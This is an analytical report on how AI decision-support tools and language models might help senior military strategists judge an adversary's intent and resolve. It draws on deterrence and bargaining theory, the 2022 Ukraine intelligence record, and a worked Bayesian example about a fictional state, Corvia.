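# AI support for senior military strategists judging an adversary's intent and resolve

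## What intent and resolve are, and why they are hard to judge

Governments try to estimate a rival's intent and resolve before and during a crisis. Intent is what the rival aims to do, and under what conditions. Resolve is how much loss and risk it will accept before giving way. Both differ from capability, which is what the rival is able to do with the forces, money and industry it has. Analysts can measure much of a rival's capability from satellite photographs and budgets. They cannot observe intent directly, and the rival's leaders may not yet have decided what they intend to do.

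Deterrence depends on judging an adversary's intent and resolve roughly correctly. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in describing deterrence as a mix of credible threats and assurances that keeps an adversary from doing something unwanted. A government that wants to deter has to know what the adversary values, state its threat clearly, make the threat believable, and persuade the adversary that it won't be punished if it complies. Each of these steps requires guessing how people on the other side see things.

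Resolve also depends on what is at stake. A state may accept enormous losses over one piece of territory and almost none over another. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer, in *Resolve in International Politics* (2016), treats resolve as the product of a situation (what is at stake and what would be lost by fighting) and of people's traits, such as patience and tolerance of risk. The question "How resolved is Beijing?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the issue at stake and the losses Beijing would face.

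### Ukraine, 2022

The Russian invasion of Ukraine shows that evidence of an adversary's capability may not reveal its intent or resolve. From the autumn of 2021, American agencies watched Russian forces gather near the Ukrainian border. On 1 December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told reporters in Riga that the United States did not know whether Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, but that Putin was building the capacity to do so at short notice. On 18 February 2022, President Joe Biden said he was convinced Putin had decided to invade. The invasion began six days later.

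French intelligence services had watched the same build-up and reached a different view. General Thierry Burkhard, then chief of the French defence staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that his services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to do Russia so much harm that Moscow would choose another course. Their estimate of the harm was sound, but they misjudged Putin's intent because he did not share that estimate.

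The Americans read Moscow's intent correctly but were much worse at predicting how the war would go. According to press reports in early February, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, explained part of the error to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 10 March. He had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight because he thought they were less ready than they should have been, which he called "a bad assessment on my part."

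Berrier had inferred resolve from readiness, which is a measure of capability. This inference is easy to make because agencies can collect evidence of readiness but little evidence of will. Two months later Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that will to fight and capacity to fight were both hard to analyse and that the agencies were reviewing their methods. At the same hearing, Senator Angus King complained that the agencies had made the opposite mistake the year before, when they overestimated the Afghan army.

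The case is an imperfect guide to judging adversaries because Ukraine was a partner. American soldiers had been training its troops for years, so Washington had far better access to Ukrainian units than it would have to a rival's. If anything, that makes the error more worrying. The forecast of a quick collapse was also based on an overestimate of the Russian army, and no one can say exactly how much of the error came from misjudging Russian capability and how much from misjudging Ukrainian resolve. Moscow underestimated Ukrainian resistance too, and planned a war on that basis.

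### Why an adversary's word is weak evidence

Strategists can seldom learn what a rival wants and will endure by asking. James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), an article that still shapes much of the field. War destroys things that both sides value, so in principle there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misstate them.

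In a simplified version of Fearon's model, two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war causes losses of a to A and b to B, measured relative to the value of the prize. A can expect p − a from war, and B can expect 1 − p − b. Any division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b leaves both better off than fighting. B has high resolve when b is low, either because it cares a great deal about the prize or because it cares little about its losses, and it will then fight rather than accept a poor offer.

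Now suppose A does not know b. For illustration, suppose p is 0.5, a is 0.1, and b is 0.05 if B is resolute or 0.30 if B is irresolute. A can demand 0.55, which either kind of B will accept, or 0.80, which only an irresolute B will accept. A resolute B would fight over the larger demand, leaving A with 0.40. The larger demand gives A more on average as long as A puts the probability that B is resolute below 62.5 per cent. A rational A may therefore choose a demand that it knows could lead to war, and that choice depends on a single estimate of B's resolve.

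B cannot prove that it is resolute by saying so. An irresolute B would say the same thing, because it keeps 0.45 if A believes the announcement and makes the modest demand, but only 0.20 if A does not. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement. The same problem applies to intent, since a government planning an attack and a government planning an exercise will both describe their troop movements as an exercise.

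Fearon assumes that leaders weigh evidence sensibly. Lonergan adds that differences in strategic culture and individual misperception can cause even an honest message to be misread. Statements can still be informative when states share interests or expect to deal with each other for decades, because they then lose something by lying. Fearon's model applies most strongly to the crises that worry strategists most, in which each side gains by looking tougher than it is.

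### Signals, indices and costs

If an adversary can easily bluff with words, the analyst has to look for evidence that a bluffer could not easily produce. Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning depends on an understanding between the parties, such as a diplomatic note or the recall of an ambassador. It carries no proof that it is true. An index is a statement or action that observers believe is inherently linked to what the state can do or intends to do.

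In late January 2022, weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, Reuters cited American officials as saying that Russia had moved blood supplies for the wounded close to the border. Troops on exercise have little use for large stocks of blood, which also spoil. If the report was right, the blood was an index of Russia's intent, whereas its assurances that it would not attack were signals. In practice, observers must first establish that an index exists, and Ukraine's defence ministry denied this report at the time. Jervis pointed out the deeper difficulty that a state can start to manipulate indices once it learns which ones its rivals watch.

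Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) examines the question from the sender's side. A costly signal is an act that a bluffing state would find too expensive or risky to imitate, and the paper distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by making it painful to back down later, for instance by issuing a public threat that voters or allies will remember. They can also sink costs by spending something now that they can't recover whatever happens, for instance by mobilising reserves. In Fearon's model, leaders generally do better by tying their hands, but this brings a greater risk of war because a leader who can't easily back down may have to fight.

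Scholars disagree about whether public threats really tie leaders' hands. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined a series of American crises and found that leaders preferred vague threats that left them room to retreat, and that the public cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether the president's actions matched the president's words. If they are right, a strategist should ask who at home would punish a rival for breaking a public vow before giving that vow much weight.

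In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon presented a hypothetical crisis to current and former members of the Israeli parliament. Public threats and mobilisations both made the legislators think a state was more likely to stand firm, much as the theory predicts. But the legislators differed a good deal in how credible they found the same signal, and the differences were more closely related to their general outlook on foreign policy than to their military or political experience. They read a short scenario without intelligence files or a staff, so the result is better evidence of first reactions than of considered assessments.

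Even a costly signal that everyone reads correctly leaves doubt about what the adversary will do. By mid-February 2022 Russia had more than 150,000 troops around Ukraine, an expensive deployment that a government with no serious interest in the outcome would hardly have made. It was good evidence that Moscow cared but much weaker evidence about what Moscow would do, since a state determined to extract concessions might have deployed the same force as one determined to conquer.

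### What leaders and agencies actually look at

All this describes how a careful observer should weigh evidence. Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) uses some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how observers weighed it in practice. It covers British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term.

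Yarhi-Milo found that political leaders relied on their own theories of the adversary and on vivid impressions, especially from private meetings. Neville Chamberlain gave great weight to his face-to-face talks with Hitler, and meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to change Reagan's mind about Soviet aims. Leaders sometimes disregarded the costly actions that, according to signalling theory, they should have watched. Intelligence organisations inferred the adversary's intentions from inventories of its weapons and forces, which they had organised themselves to collect. Berrier's testimony in 2022 fits the agencies' pattern fairly well.

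Both habits make some sense, because a meeting can convey things about a person that a satellite cannot, and an attack does require forces. But a leader and an agency may judge the same adversary from almost separate bodies of evidence, so that their disagreement about intent is really about what counts as evidence of it. Three cases from two countries are too few to show how common this is, though the extensive archival record makes the account of each one hard to dismiss.

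A related debate is whether a state's backing down in the past shows that it will back down now. The answer matters because governments have fought wars partly to avoid looking weak. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis pay little attention to an adversary's record and judge threats by the present balance of power and the interests at stake. His most striking case is Berlin, over which Nikita Khrushchev issued ultimatums in 1958 and 1961 and let both lapse. If past behaviour governed credibility, American officials should have taken Soviet threats less seriously over time. Press found that they took them more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

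People who argue that reputation matters often cite Hitler, who told his generals in August 1939 that he had seen at Munich what feeble creatures his opponents were. Press answers that Hitler's case to the generals depended mainly on British and French military weakness. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo make the more general objection that reputation has already had much of its effect by the time a crisis breaks out, because states known for standing firm attract fewer challenges. Looking only inside crises would miss this effect. Their statistical study of interstate disputes found that countries that had backed down before were more likely to face a new challenge.

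The two findings can both be true, since Press studied how leaders reason once a confrontation is under way and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied who gets challenged. In an experiment by Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), members of the American public compared pairs of hypothetical states and used capabilities, stakes, current signals and past actions together. The experiment measured how observers judge resolve, and observers can be wrong about what a past retreat meant. For someone advising in a crisis, an adversary's past actions seem to be legitimate evidence that should seldom outweigh what the adversary stands to gain or lose this time.

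### Who makes the judgement

In the United States, the people who must put all this together include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the president's principal military adviser), the heads of the intelligence agencies, senior civilians at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, and the officers who lead the combatant commands. A combatant command runs American forces across a region, such as the Indo-Pacific, or for a function, such as nuclear deterrence. Other countries have equivalents, but most of the public documentation is American.

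Admiral Samuel Paparo heads Indo-Pacific Command. His annual statement to Congress, *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture* (Paparo, 2026), describes a military posture intended to make "aggression infeasible, escalation unattractive, and conflict unbearable" for China. The first aim is largely a matter of capability. The other two depend on how leaders in Beijing weigh gains against losses, and so on their intent and resolve. Paparo also wants exercises and deployments to leave adversaries in no doubt of American "capability and will", so the command sends signals as well as reading them. The command prepares diplomatic, informational, economic and financial options for a crisis alongside military ones, and Paparo wants to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

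An AI system's success in choosing targets is poor evidence that it will help judge a rival's intentions. Whether a shape in an image is a missile launcher is a question about a physical object, and analysts can often check the answer within hours or days. There are thousands of such images, which gives a machine the examples it needs to learn. Judgements of intent and resolve concern people who may change their minds, partly in response to what the judging side does. There are few comparable cases, and the outcome may not show who was right. If an attack never comes, deterrence may have worked, or the adversary may never have planned one.

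### The software in use

Most of the public record, however, is about targeting and staff work. Two kinds of software matter here. A decision-support system informs a human decision without making it or carrying it out. A language model is an AI system trained on text. It can answer questions, summarise documents, make forecasts and play roles, and its output is fluent whether or not it is right. A military system may combine one or more language models with other tools.

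In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology define decision support more broadly. They describe a system that takes in many kinds of data, produces information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, shares a common body of knowledge and connects to existing systems. It also automates some of the steps that follow a decision, such as sending formatted orders. They suggest that for a combatant commander it might highlight unusual behaviour by an adversary, assess the risk and propose ways to deter. A strategist would want this kind of help, but it appears only as one illustration in a table. Their detailed cases are ammunition resupply and air sortie planning, and they leave decisions at higher levels of command to a later paper.

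The best-known American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to detect objects in drone video with software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also report that every combatant command held licences by early 2026. In *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to a House subcommittee that May, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), put the number of users above 50,000 and described a display shared by everyone from deployed operators to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president.

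Maven has thus reached the people who judge intent, but that does not mean it helps them judge it. Stanley credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and with cutting the time to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. The testimony contains no figure for how well anyone predicted what Iran would do or how much it would endure. In September 2026, the website of Stanley's own office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), still described Maven as a "tactical AI platform" for analysing sensor data and detecting objects.

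Language models reach a much larger group through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Stanley counted over 1.2 million users by May. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude is not on the portal because the company and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and the department expects ChatGPT to help with document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. In the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, a Pentagon official gives the typical example of XVIII Airborne Corps writing a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of nine to twelve months.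 An assessment of a rival's intentions usually draws on secret reporting, which does not belong on an unclassified system. However, Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 calls for such models at every level of classification.

That memorandum also created Project Grant, the one American programme whose stated purpose comes close to this report's subject. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, lists it among seven "pace-setting projects" and says it is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The department's accompanying press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, repeats the memorandum's sentence about the project and adds nothing. The trade publication Breaking Defense called the project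 the "most mysteriously described initiative" of the seven.

Little more has been made public since, and the fullest account is a few lines of Stanley's testimony. Project Grant is one of the department's intelligence projects, and Indo-Pacific Command co-leads it. Together with another project, it is supposed to break down barriers between "Title 10 and Title 50 data". Title 10 of American law broadly covers the armed forces, and Title 50 covers intelligence activities. Hegseth's memorandum required a first demonstration within six months, by July 2026, but no public report of one has surfaced. In November the office, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Office, removed basic details of its priorities and structure from its website, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm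 who was running Maven.

One plausible reading is that the project combines records of American patrols, exercises and other military activity with intelligence on how the adversary reacts, and looks for patterns that show which pressure works. "Interpretable results" might then mean either reactions that analysts can make sense of or AI output that comes with its reasons. The Pentagon has not said which. If the project does match American actions to an adversary's reactions, it faces Jervis's problem. A rival's reaction to a patrol becomes much less useful as evidence of resolve once its commanders know that someone in Hawaii is recording it.

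## Framing the question and choosing what the machine should do

In a crisis, a minister may well ask the staff, "Will they fight?" Nobody can answer that usefully, because it doesn't specify who "they" are, what counts as fighting, or by when. Two officers can both answer "probably" when one means a skirmish this week and the other means a war within a year. A language model will also produce an answer, but the staff won't be able to tell later whether it was right.

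In an invented case, Corvia, a large coastal state, faces a small island across a strait. The island plans to sign a defence agreement with a distant ally. Corvia gathers warships, aircraft and missile units along its coast and threatens to blockade the strait unless the island drops the plan. A military staff in the allied country must tell its government what Corvia intends and how much it would endure.

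### Questions that events can answer

A usable question names an actor, an act, a threshold and a date. Organisers of forecasting tournaments write questions this way because they have to score the answers. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, uses 303 such questions from a four-year American tournament and gives this example: "Will Serbia be officially granted EU candidacy by 31 December 2011?" The word "officially" sets the threshold, so a friendly speech in Brussels would not count.

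To judge Corvia's intent, the staff might ask, "Will Corvian forces stop, divert or fire on at least five foreign merchant ships in the strait by 30 June?" Intent includes the conditions under which a state would act, so the staff should answer this twice, first assuming that the island signs the agreement and then assuming that it doesn't. Answers of 60 and 10 per cent would suggest that Corvia mainly wants to stop the agreement, while 60 and 55 per cent would suggest that the agreement is a pretext.

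Resolve needs its own question, which has to specify the harm or risk the adversary would face by persisting. The staff might ask, "If Corvia starts a blockade and allied warships begin escorting merchant ships, will Corvian forces still be stopping ships 30 days later?" They can then suppose greater harm, such as Corvia losing a warship or a third of its export income, and see at what point the estimated probability that it persists drops.

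Corvia's intent can be strong while its resolve is weak, or the reverse, and a single figure for "the chance of war" would not show which. Corvia may be set on a blockade that it would abandon as soon as the first escort appeared. Or it may have no plan to act this summer but be ready to fight for months if the island signs. Escorts look promising in the first case. In the second, they might provoke Corvia, while reassurance could keep it from acting.

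The CIA tried something close to this in the mid-1970s. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes a project in which a group of analysts regularly put probabilities on hypotheses about the Middle East. One was that Syria "plans to initiate major military action against Israel within 30 days". This hypothesis has an actor, an act and a deadline, but the word "plans" makes it hard to check afterwards. If thirty days pass quietly, Syria may have dropped its plan or never had one. Asking whether Syria will take the action removes that ambiguity, but the answer then depends on Syria's opportunities and Israel's efforts at deterrence as well as Syria's intent. That drawback seems acceptable for a staff that wants to learn from its record, and it can still discuss plans in the written assessment.

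### Updating the estimate

Once the question is clear, the staff should be able to defend how far new evidence moves the answer. Let "resolved" mean that Corvia would keep up its blockade for 30 days against escorts, and "bluffing" mean that it would not. For each piece of evidence, the staff estimates how probable it would be if Corvia were resolved and how probable it would be if Corvia were bluffing. Following Bayes' theorem, they divide the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio, then multiply the current odds that Corvia is resolved by that ratio to get the new odds.

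Suppose the staff starts with a 30 per cent probability that Corvia will hold out. Ideally this comes from a base rate, how often states in comparable disputes have held out. Corvia then mobilises its reserves. A resolved Corvia would very probably do that, but a bluffing one might too, since mobilising makes a bluff look real. Later Corvia sends its tankers on a long detour around the strait, at heavy daily cost to its exporters. Few bluffing governments would accept that expense, so the detour is a costly signal.

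| Evidence | Probability if resolved | Probability if bluffing | Likelihood ratio | Chance that Corvia is resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 30% |
| Mobilisation | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 44% |
| Costly signal | 60% | 10% | 6 | 82% |

In odds, 30 per cent is 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.8 gives 0.77, or 44 per cent. Multiplying that by 6 gives 4.63, or 82 per cent. The mobilisation is the more dramatic event, but it moves the estimate much less because a bluffer could easily have done the same.

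The result depends on the figures that go in. If the staff had started at 10 per cent, the same evidence would have raised it to 55 per cent. If a bluffing Corvia had a 30 per cent chance of diverting its tankers, the final figure would be 61 per cent. Ordinary software is well suited to working through such variations, and doing so shows the staff which of its disagreements affect the answer.

The classic error is to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose an attaché's cable, a newspaper story and a summary from a friendly intelligence service all report the mobilisation, and all three rely on the same port official. Once the official had talked, the second and third reports would have appeared whether Corvia was resolved or bluffing, so they add no evidence. A staff that treats the three reports as independent multiplies the odds by 1.8 three times instead of once and gets 71 per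 cent instead of 44. The tanker diversion would then raise the estimate to 94 per cent instead of 82.

Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, reports on earlier CIA research that split this work between people and a computer. Analysts supplied only the likelihood ratios, and the computer stored the odds and did the multiplying. Zlotnick cites psychological research suggesting that people are better at weighing a single item than at adding up a whole body of evidence. Analysts using the method also suppose each hypothesis true in turn, which gives them less reason to defend an opinion already on file. In the later Middle East project, however, Schweitzer still noticed a slight tendency among analysts to manipulate the results when they disliked the trend in their own numbers.

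Most evidence in a real crisis is weak. In Schweitzer's worked example, an Israeli minister describes the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks such a statement is 99 per cent likely if Israel is planning an attack within 30 days and 80 per cent likely if it isn't, so the estimated probability that it is planning one rises only from 10 to 12 per cent.

Zlotnick also found several places where easy arithmetic depends on a hard judgement. One is the hypothesis that covers everything except the feared event. "No blockade" includes both a Corvia that has lost interest and one that is applying every pressure short of a blockade. By the time troops move, earlier threats have usually ruled out a loss of interest, and a state applying heavy pressure would move troops almost as readily as one about to attack. If the staff therefore raised the chance of mobilisation under bluffing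 from 50 to 85 per cent, the mobilisation would lift its estimate of a blockade only from 30 to 31 per cent. Zlotnick thought this explained why evidence near the climax of a crisis so often looks ambiguous at the time and obvious afterwards.

The actions of the staff's own government are also hard to use as evidence, because they may be meant to change what the adversary does. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst reasoning mechanically would raise the odds of missiles, because such warnings are more common when missiles are on the way. But Kennedy issued the warnings to lower those odds. Zlotnick advised estimating the effect of such an act on the adversary directly. Any system that reads the news about Corvia will find many allied warnings, and someone has to make sure it doesn't treat them as signs of Corvian resolve.

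Reports may also be false. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the staff would receive a report of diverted tankers when none had been diverted, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 3.4 and the final estimate from 82 per cent to 72. Evidence also becomes less reliable over time, because governments reconsider. A Corvian assurance from January is a poor guide to policy in June, but the machine's estimate will not reflect this unless someone programs it to give older evidence less weight.

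The CIA's computer could only multiply likelihoods, but a language model can also propose them, readily producing figures such as "60 per cent" and "10 per cent" with a paragraph of reasons for each. Schweitzer warned that people tend to read too much precision into a number, even one from an expert. It seems safer for analysts to write down their own figures before they see the model's, and then to look into the large differences.

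### Prediction and judgement

The CIA's division of labour rested on a view of what people and machines each do well. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) give a more general version, drawn from economics. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, such as the identity of a vehicle or next month's fuel demand. Judgement means deciding what is valuable and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Because judgement complements prediction, machine learning raises the demand for people who can decide what to predict and what to do about it as it makes prediction easier.

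They then sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgement is. Logistics and administration have good data and clear goals, so they suit automation. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so they suit people and machines working together. Strategy and command have sparse data and require difficult judgements, so people keep the advantage there. They consider it risky to automate tasks with clear goals but poor data, and give the example of a weapon that fires on the wrong target. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), a later article, also argues that war may lack both the data and the clear judgement that AI depends on.

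On these definitions, reading resolve is mostly prediction, because the staff is trying to estimate how much Corvia would bear. Estimating another government's payoffs is a different task from setting one's own, although it looks like judgement because it also concerns values.

Fearon's bargaining model shows the difference. The 62.5 per cent threshold, below which A should make the larger demand, comes from A's own payoffs, while the estimate compared with it depends on evidence about B. If the allied government faced those payoffs, the correct reading of Corvia's mobilisation, 44 per cent, would favour the larger demand, but the triple-counted reading of 71 per cent would not. A clerical error in the prediction would therefore change the policy even though nobody's goals had changed.

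The prediction still depends on the staff's judgement. They chose 30 days as the test of holding out and decided which past disputes count as comparable. They must also decide whether a false alarm is worse than a missed warning. *From Exploitation to Augmentation*, a paper on military decisions, makes a similar distinction between "inference-based" decisions about what the situation is and "value-based" decisions about what to do, and argues that AI affects them differently. Assessing Corvia is an inference-based decision, but the question itself reflects the staff's values.

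The main difficulty is that the machine has very few blockades to learn from, even when a well-framed question gives it a clear goal. This makes the task close to the kind that Goldfarb and Lindsay call risky to automate. Precise wording makes it possible to check an estimate, but doesn't make the estimate better informed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* reviews the book from which Goldfarb and Lindsay take their definition of prediction. It says that AI is at its best where data are rich and people can be confident in the predictions, and that it is not suited to "known unknowns", the things people know they don't know. Corvia's resolve is a known unknown in this sense.

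In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay argues that AI systems improve through repeated training, but wars are rare and unlike one another. He recalls David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas objected that engineers could not test the software under realistic conditions before it was needed, and that an enemy could change the features it relied on. Both objections also apply to a system for judging an adversary's resolve.

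These arguments predate today's language models or were written when they were new, and their point about the shortage of comparable cases has since weakened. A system trained only on past blockades would have almost no data to learn from. A language model has learned from histories, memoirs, speeches and news about many kinds of confrontation, and can offer a reasoned estimate about a case with few close precedents. The shortage now matters most for checking how good those estimates are.

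In *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Peter Layton argues that only humans can reasonably assess an opponent's will, because the assessment is qualitative. He also argues that decision-support systems will steer commanders towards what they can count, such as destroyed equipment. The first argument is too strong as a claim about what machines can never do, since forecasters routinely put numbers on what governments will do and language models routinely handle qualitative material. As a possible example of steering, Layton offers Ukraine's turn to positional warfare in 2023 as its Delta system spread, but he calls the link "conceivable, but unprovable". The worry about counting is still reasonable, because intelligence agencies inferred intentions from weapons inventories long before they had AI, and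 a system given mostly ship counts will base its assessment of resolve mostly on them.

### Jobs for the machine

"Use AI on the Corvia problem" is as vague as "Will they fight?" The staff could give a machine at least six jobs, which differ a good deal in what they require and in how much harm a mistake would do.

The most obvious task is summarising. Even before the internet, Schweitzer compared analysts to the neck of a funnel whose top grew wider every year. A language model can condense a night's reporting on Corvia before the morning meeting, provided it has access to that reporting at the right level of classification and a record of where each item came from. The danger is that the summary drops the caveats, or says "multiple reports indicate" when the reports all rest on one port official, which is the triple-counting error again. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from CETaS,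 a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, drew on seven months of research across British intelligence and assessment bodies. It treats how such material reaches senior decision-makers as a separate problem, and examines whether they are equipped to assess its limitations and uncertainty. For judging resolve, a summary that groups reports by original source would be more useful than a shorter one.

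A machine can also list rival hypotheses. This needs little beyond a clear question and the main facts, and it addresses a weakness in the CIA projects. Schweitzer admitted that the four Middle East hypotheses did not cover every possibility and might overlap, though the calculation treated them as complete and separate. Asked about Corvia, a model might add that its leaders have not decided, that they want the right to inspect cargo and would settle for that, or that a regional commander is exceeding orders. A strategist can read ten such suggestions in a few minutes and loses nothing by rejecting a bad one. But a long list can look complete when it isn't. Skiadas (2025), in *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, reports the hope that these tools will help analysts detect patterns and generate hypotheses, but asks whether they might merely amplify existing biases. They could easily do so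 if the prompt already describes Corvia as an aggressor preparing a blockade.

Watching for departures from routine suits machines better than anything else on the list, since there is so much data on ship tracks, flights and radio traffic. The system needs a long record of normal behaviour and sensors that have not changed much over that time. It can watch every port all night, which no staff can. But the events it looks for are rare, so even a fairly accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one week in 200 comes just before a blockade, and the system raises an alarm in 90 per cent of those weeks and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Only about one alarm in twelve would be real. Zlotnick saw the same problem in strategic warning: the status quo usually continues, and a method has to catch the exceptions without raising too many false alarms. An alarm also shows only that something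 has changed, not why. Ships may leave port early for a blockade, an exercise or a typhoon.

For forecasting, the machine needs the kind of dated question set out above, a base rate and a record of scored forecasts. Martin notes that among people, accuracy on past questions is the best guide to future accuracy, and a buyer of forecasting software might reasonably apply the same test. The case for using AI to forecast has become much stronger. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing at OpenAI, report in *AI and International Security* that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. They list forecasting and situational awareness among the functions of statecraft that AI may change, and leave open what it would take for AI to surpass people at devising strategy. An average over many topics may hide poor results on threatened blockades, and there have been few of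 those to check forecasts against. The forecast also depends on what the allied government does next, so the staff has to ask for a separate forecast under each option it is considering.

A more ambitious use is to have a language model play Corvia in a wargame. The model needs a detailed account of Corvia's aims, its internal politics, and what it knows or wrongly believes. The staff can replay the crisis dozens of times in an afternoon and may see moves they hadn't considered. But those moves come from the model's training and the staff's instructions, and no one can tell how closely they match what real Corvian leaders would choose. In experiments, AI-played adversaries have behaved differently when such training or instructions changed. If the model backs down in 70 of 100 games, the staff should not enter that result in the Bayesian table as evidence about Corvia, because it is a fact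 about the model.

Finally, the machine can criticise the staff's own draft. The staff should first set out their evidence, likelihoods and assumptions in the draft, so that the machine has specific claims to test. They could then ask which judgements rest on a single source, what a resolved Corvia would have done by now that it hasn't, or whether the draft moves from intent to resolve without justification. By this stage the staff have already formed a view, and they can check each objection against the file. The machine may raise too many trivial objections, or raise so few that the staff become overconfident in the draft. A model that helped to write the draft is also likely to miss the same problems the draft does, so the staff should use a different model as the critic, or at least the same model without the earlier conversation.

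For a staff just starting to use the machine, criticism and listing hypotheses look like the best first uses. Mistakes in these tasks do little harm, and people can catch them without waiting to see what Corvia does. Summarising is also a good first use if the sources stay visible. Forecasts deserve weight in proportion to the machine's forecasting record, and having the machine play the adversary is most useful for finding questions to put to the analysts.

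### Sharpening a commander's intuition

All of these jobs have the machine supply material for deliberate analysis. There is also a case for building tools around the way commanders actually decide, which is often fast and intuitive. Søren Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers and found, in a study published in 2022, that they made key planning decisions through professional judgement, discretion and intuition. A US Army handbook from 2023 allows a commander who is very short of time to have the staff develop a single course of action, often chosen by intuition. If leaders are going to rely on intuition anyway, software that improves it might do more good than software designed to overrule it.

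Three kinds of tool could help a commander while leaving the decision to them. One would rank possible courses of action by terrain, weather, forces and objectives, so that a commander short of time starts from a few good candidates. Another would help the commander picture the situation, with diagrams of how the main elements relate and simulations to test their first impression. A third would track sleep, heart rate and reaction times, and warn commanders when they are too tired to trust their own judgment.

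The argument covers only possible benefits and leaves open whether they outweigh the dangers, which include deference to the machine, the loss of skills through disuse and confusion over who is responsible. Monitoring a general's body also requires consent and strong data protection, especially because a rival would want the data.

Daniel Kahneman, a sceptic of intuition, and Gary Klein, a defender of it, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition becomes reliable only where the environment has regular patterns and people get enough feedback to learn them. Officers get such feedback on moving troops and ships through years of exercises, but hardly anyone gets it on a foreign government's resolve, such as how much punishment it will accept. The fatigue monitor would be useful whatever the subject. The ranking tool needs more care, because it cannot rank responses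 to Corvia without some assumption about how Corvia would react. A list that puts "escort merchant ships" first may depend on an estimate of Corvian resolve that nobody on the staff has seen or approved. The staff should ask for that estimate and change it to see whether the ranking holds.

### Better information about intentions

Sticher is more optimistic about what machines can contribute. In *War and peace in the age of AI*, Sticher argues that decision-makers will end up with better and more relevant information about their adversaries' intentions and actions, despite the attention AI-made disinformation receives. Because uncertainty shapes so much of how states deal with each other, this would change international politics.

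If Sticher is right, the consequences could be large, because better information would weaken one of Fearon's reasons for war. If the allied government had known exactly what Corvia would bear, it could have offered terms that Corvia preferred to a blockade. Information about actions is already improving, since commercial satellites and software make it hard to hide a fleet. The argument is weaker for intentions, as the French misreading of the Russian build-up showed. Jervis's warning about manipulated indices also applies to whatever the machines monitor.

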